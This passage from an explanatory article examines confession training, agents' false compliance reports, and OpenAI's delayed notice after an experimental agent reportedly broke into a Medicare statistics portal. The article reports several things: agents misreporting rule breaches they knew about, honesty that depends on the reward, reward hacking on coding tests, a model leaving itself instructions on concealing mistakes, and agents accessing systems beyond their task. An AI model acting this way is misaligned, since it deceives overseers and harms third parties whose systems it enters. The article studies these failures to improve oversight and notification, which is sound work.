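In experiments by Marks's own group, training on self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five new kinds of test, three of which used models the researchers had trained to lie. The group also tried to create an output reserved for honest statements, as OpenAI does with confessions, but this worked no better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then using the special format. Marks still thinks such an output should be possible. He suggests testing whether OpenAI has achieved one by asking for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question from the user and comparing the results.

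### Breaches the agent doesn't recognise

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that a model is less likely to confess a breach it committed through confusion than a deliberate one. This is reassuring about deception, but forgotten cleanup is often a breach through confusion, so a model may not report it.

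What a confession could reveal about key 17 depends on why the key is still active.

| Why the key is still active | What the confession would probably contain |
|---|---|
| The agent skipped the revocation to save time | An admission, with evidence |
| The agent forgot, but its context still shows the key's creation | An admission, if the agent lists removing temporary access among its instructions |
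| Nobody told the agent to revoke keys | Nothing, unless the agent infers the duty |
| A script created the key without reporting it | Nothing about the key |
| The run crashed | No confession, unless a new run receives the old context |

Confession training might improve the second and third rows by teaching the model to list more implicit instructions, but it can't supply information missing from the context, as in the fourth row. OpenAI can use the method on ordinary training tasks because the judge doesn't need a verified answer about whether the model complied. But a judge that reads only the agent's log could reward a confession that omits the key if the log omits it too. Developers training a model for cleanup could give the judge the provider's list of active keys.

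Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly answer the questions a confession asks and still leave out what nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, may better reveal unexpected problems. For example, if an agent wrote "I'll revoke this key later", a monitor could check whether it did. In preliminary tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. But some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which a confession wouldn't list as a breach. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

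A specific question may reveal more than a general request. In Rocchia's test of structured records, GPT-5.6 Sol declared that nothing was open in 71 of the 100 logs with a pending query, and in 70 in a repeat test. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs that had passed the initial checks. But Rocchia asked this only about logs with missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have scored just as well.

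The same declaration appeared in the records for 99 of 100 matching logs where the results had arrived, and for all 100 the second time. Because the declaration was common whether or not it was true, it is weak evidence that nothing is open. Most of the false declarations also passed the rule checks of the review tool whose format Rocchia used. Rocchia recommends checking any such declaration against something observable, such as a call in the log with no final result.

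These records weren't confessions in OpenAI's sense, because the model had no special training for them, wrote them together with its answer and received no separate reward for them. Rocchia's experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Still, a developer who requests a confession about cleanup should probably ask the agent to list every credential it created and say whether it revoked each one, instead of asking whether anything remains. If the harness keeps its own list of outstanding duties, the harness can name key 17 in the question.

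### Agents that have the facts and still misreport them

More recent studies of agents suggest that confusion does not fully explain false reports, since agents also give them when they have the relevant facts. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examines agents that broke a rule after reading the fact that made the action forbidden. In 1,081 such cases, 70% of the reports were false if the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% otherwise. When a true log of the agent's actions was placed before the report, the rate of false accounts that made a breach look permitted fell only from 80% to 71%.

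The rate also varies greatly between models. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of 10. Both studies are of ordinary reports, and asking for a confession might have produced more admissions. Agents like these would be a harder test of confession training than OpenAI's evaluations were. Such a test would also be closer to the one Marks wants, in which a model without confession training lies when asked.

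A model may also be honest only when honesty earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models from OpenAI's o3 series after giving them information that a grader rewards either honesty or finishing the task. A version from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when the grader was said to reward honesty, and much more often when it was said to reward finishing the task. The information made little difference to an earlier version.

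A system message that requests a confession clearly signals that honesty counts, so confession training could produce honest confessions while leaving the ordinary report as misleading as before. The confessions could still be useful, but the harness has to request them and show them to the user, who would otherwise read only the report.

OpenAI's researchers planned to extend confession training to every task the company trains its models on. Better reporting is still needed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly left instructions during training for later versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

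### Punishing what a model admits

Developers may want to use confessions to train a model not to cheat, by penalising any cheating it admits. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this could make confessions less useful, because a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding its misbehaviour.

*hacktrace* (2026) tests a penalty of this general kind, based on a self-report score, in training a model to write code. When the penalty was strong enough, about 17% of attempts on new problems were honest solutions that passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty. Cheating was still below 1% late in training, so the penalty seems to have worked there. But honest solutions also had an average self-report score of 0.30, which lowered their reward, so a penalty like this also penalizes false confessions.

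The same problem could arise with a cleanup hook. Suppose the harness blocks a task from completing whenever the agent confesses that a key is still active. This check is sensible in ordinary use, but if the developer later trains the model on those runs and scores each blocked run as a failure, an agent that admits to the key will receive a lower reward than one that doesn't mention it.

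## Telling the people affected: the Medicare portal

A confession reaches only the developer who requested it, so if the agent has entered somebody else's system, the owner learns nothing until the developer tells them. In September 2026, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported such a case, which Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had just made public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

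OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. During the task, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor".

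### From the access to the announcement

Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent reaches the non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
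| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from 18 June, the date in the United States, to 10 September, the date in Australia. The elapsed time was just under 83 days.

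That period contains two delays with different causes. OpenAI took at most 54 days to learn of the access (the detection delay) and at least another 29 days to tell the agency (the notification delay). The documents establish only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so it may have known earlier. A faster email could have shortened the notification delay, but about two-thirds of the period had already passed by 12 August.

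### How the access came to light

OpenAI found the access while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations its models had affected. It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The review covered billions of runs and also identified activity involving three other Australian bodies: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

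According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI puts the cost of such a search at more than US$500,000 a day, with about 7,000 dedicated processors working through some 50 petabytes of data. The search depends on the logs still existing, which is another reason to save them before any cleanup.

The published accounts attribute the discovery to this review and don't specify whether the agent mentioned the access in its own answer. If it did, the information didn't lead to a notice for months. During training, a model's answers may go only to a grading program, and a program that checks a spending figure would not normally flag a sentence about the agent's behavior. Agents' reports also often omit what went wrong, so an operator can't rely on them to detect problems.

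The agency didn't find the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it isn't meant to. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he credits this monitoring with letting OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it suggests that much of the original delay came from how late OpenAI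 checked its logs, since a review that starts weeks after an event can't produce a notice within two days.

### Why the operator has to give the notice

In the schema example, the agent could meet its duty to tell the database owner by sending a message. But in the Medicare case, the affected party, Services Australia, had no part in the task. OpenAI set the task, so even a complete and truthful report to OpenAI would have left Services Australia uninformed.

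An agent that researches statistics may have no way to send email. Even if it can, emailing a foreign government about a security weakness would be another outside action that nobody had authorised. The recipient also might not believe the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister who tabled the documents, said the inbox OpenAI used was prone to hoaxes.

The notice also requires decisions that the agent is badly placed to make. The agency needs enough technical detail to repair the weakness, but that detail could help an attacker if it reached the wrong person. Somebody has to choose the right contact, answer questions, supply evidence and correct any errors in the notice later. OpenAI, as the operator, had the logs and staff to do this.

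But the operator can't always decide alone whether there is anything to report. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian health agency's access policies. Marles at first described the agents' contact with the other three websites as apparently "entirely normal", but OpenAI's later account was more complicated. In New South Wales, for example, a public crime-mapping tool had also returned operational logs. An operator that waits until it is certain a breach occurred may be waiting for information that only the affected party has.

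Operators also have reasons to delay, such as embarrassment and possible legal liability, but nothing in the published record shows that either caused the delay here. OpenAI did miss an obvious opportunity to disclose the access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September, at least 20 days after the security team had documented it, and the subject didn't come up. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports this, citing Guardian Australia.

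### OpenAI's defence, and the error in its email

OpenAI first attributed the notification delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave the inquiry the same explanation, saying the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to the parties affected. He said staff chose the inbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

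This defence has some merit. OpenAI was sorting through an enormous number of runs, and it has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. If it notified everyone at the first suspicion, some notices could be wrong, and some of those organisations would spend time investigating ordinary visits to public websites.

But the notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The correction is serious because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. Services Australia took only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness after its staff first saw the email.

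The comparison isn't entirely fair, since OpenAI had to find the incident among billions of runs, while the agency received a description of it. Still, the agency could have done its part of the investigation in August. According to the email, the model had created a small test file on the server. The agency also had the server, so it could find and remove the file if nobody had already deleted it.

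OpenAI largely abandoned the defence. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At the hearing, Kwon said that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

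That policy addresses the concern about accuracy if the early notice separates what OpenAI has confirmed from what it is still checking. An August notice that OpenAI was still checking whether the model had retrieved credentials would have been more useful than a wrong reassurance in September.

### Which deadlines applied?

No specific deadline clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Kwon described the company's notices as "voluntary actions" for which it had been trying to develop a standard. The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. (Whether the access itself broke the law is a separate question, which a government taskforce was examining.)

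Australia's Privacy Act already has a scheme for notifying people of data breaches. An organisation with grounds to suspect a breach has 30 days to assess it. But the scheme covers personal information, and the agent apparently reached none. The duty also normally falls on the organisation that holds the information, which here would be Services Australia, and it didn't know about the access.

Disclosure rules outside Australia came up after another OpenAI incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. However, the text of Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay". The 15-day and two-day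 limits appear in the Act's article on high-risk systems, where they run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

These rules probably did not cover an internal model's access to an Australian website, but they show how much a deadline depends on the event from which it is counted. The table applies the two time limits to the Medicare dates.

| If the clock starts when | Two-day limit ends | 15-day limit ends | Would the email of 10 September have been on time? |
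|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the files (19 June) | 21 June | 4 July | No |
| OpenAI documents the access (12 August) | 14 August | 27 August | No |
| OpenAI finishes checking the facts (assumed to be 10 September) | 12 September | 25 September | Yes |

If the reporting period started at the time of the access, it would end before an operator without good monitoring knew it had anything to report. In this case, the 15-day limit would have passed before the Hugging Face attack that led to the review. If the reporting period started when the operator finished checking, the operator would be under almost no pressure, because it decides when checking is finished. Starting from the first credible sign avoids both problems. OpenAI's email would then have been 14 days late under the longer limit.

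But even that rule doesn't shorten the detection delay. The deadline starts only when the operator becomes aware of a problem, and an operator that never reviews its logs never becomes aware of one. A rule for agents with internet access would therefore need a separate deadline for reviewing logs, such as a review of every run within a week.

A report under Article 55 also goes to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI could have met that deadline without telling Services Australia anything, and the agency would then have depended on the regulator to pass the report on.

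### Research finding, public report or private notice

How a company classifies an incident can decide whether any deadline applies. After the German wiki incident, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (models doing things nobody intended) largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications. SiliconANGLE contrasts this with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI handled through its normal security process and disclosed publicly the next day. The Medicare access did reach OpenAI's security team, so classification doesn't fully explain that delay. Still, researchers can take months to complete an analysis before publishing, while the owner of an affected server may need to act the same day.

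On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six incident reports. Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare access didn't appear to be among them. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible". Some delay in publishing is reasonable because a public description of a weakness can attract attackers before the owner has repaired it. Government staff in Canberra were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. These concerns don't justify delaying a private notice to the owner, who has to make the repair.

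### An email in an inbox

OpenAI sent its notice to an email address where members of the public can report security problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day. The email arrived early on a Thursday, and the cybersecurity team opened it almost 36 hours later. Senior officials outside the agency took longer to hear of it, and the prime minister's office found out about nine days after the email arrived.

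Some of this delay was the government's responsibility, and Gallagher acknowledged that it could manage the inbox better. But OpenAI could have shortened the delay by also telephoning the agency or contacting the national cybersecurity authorities. A reply from someone at the agency who can act on the email would be better evidence that OpenAI had fulfilled its duty to notify than a record that the email was sent. Joshi and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a signed receipt for notices to a security officer. Until a reply arrives, the operator should keep trying other contacts.

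According to Guardian Australia's source, OpenAI's legal and security staff used AI to help word and format the email, and people checked the final version. Kwon had told the inquiry that he didn't think AI had been used but would confirm. It is reasonable for a model to draft such a notice, but the staff who send it still have to compare it with the logs. In this case, the check missed the statement about credentials.
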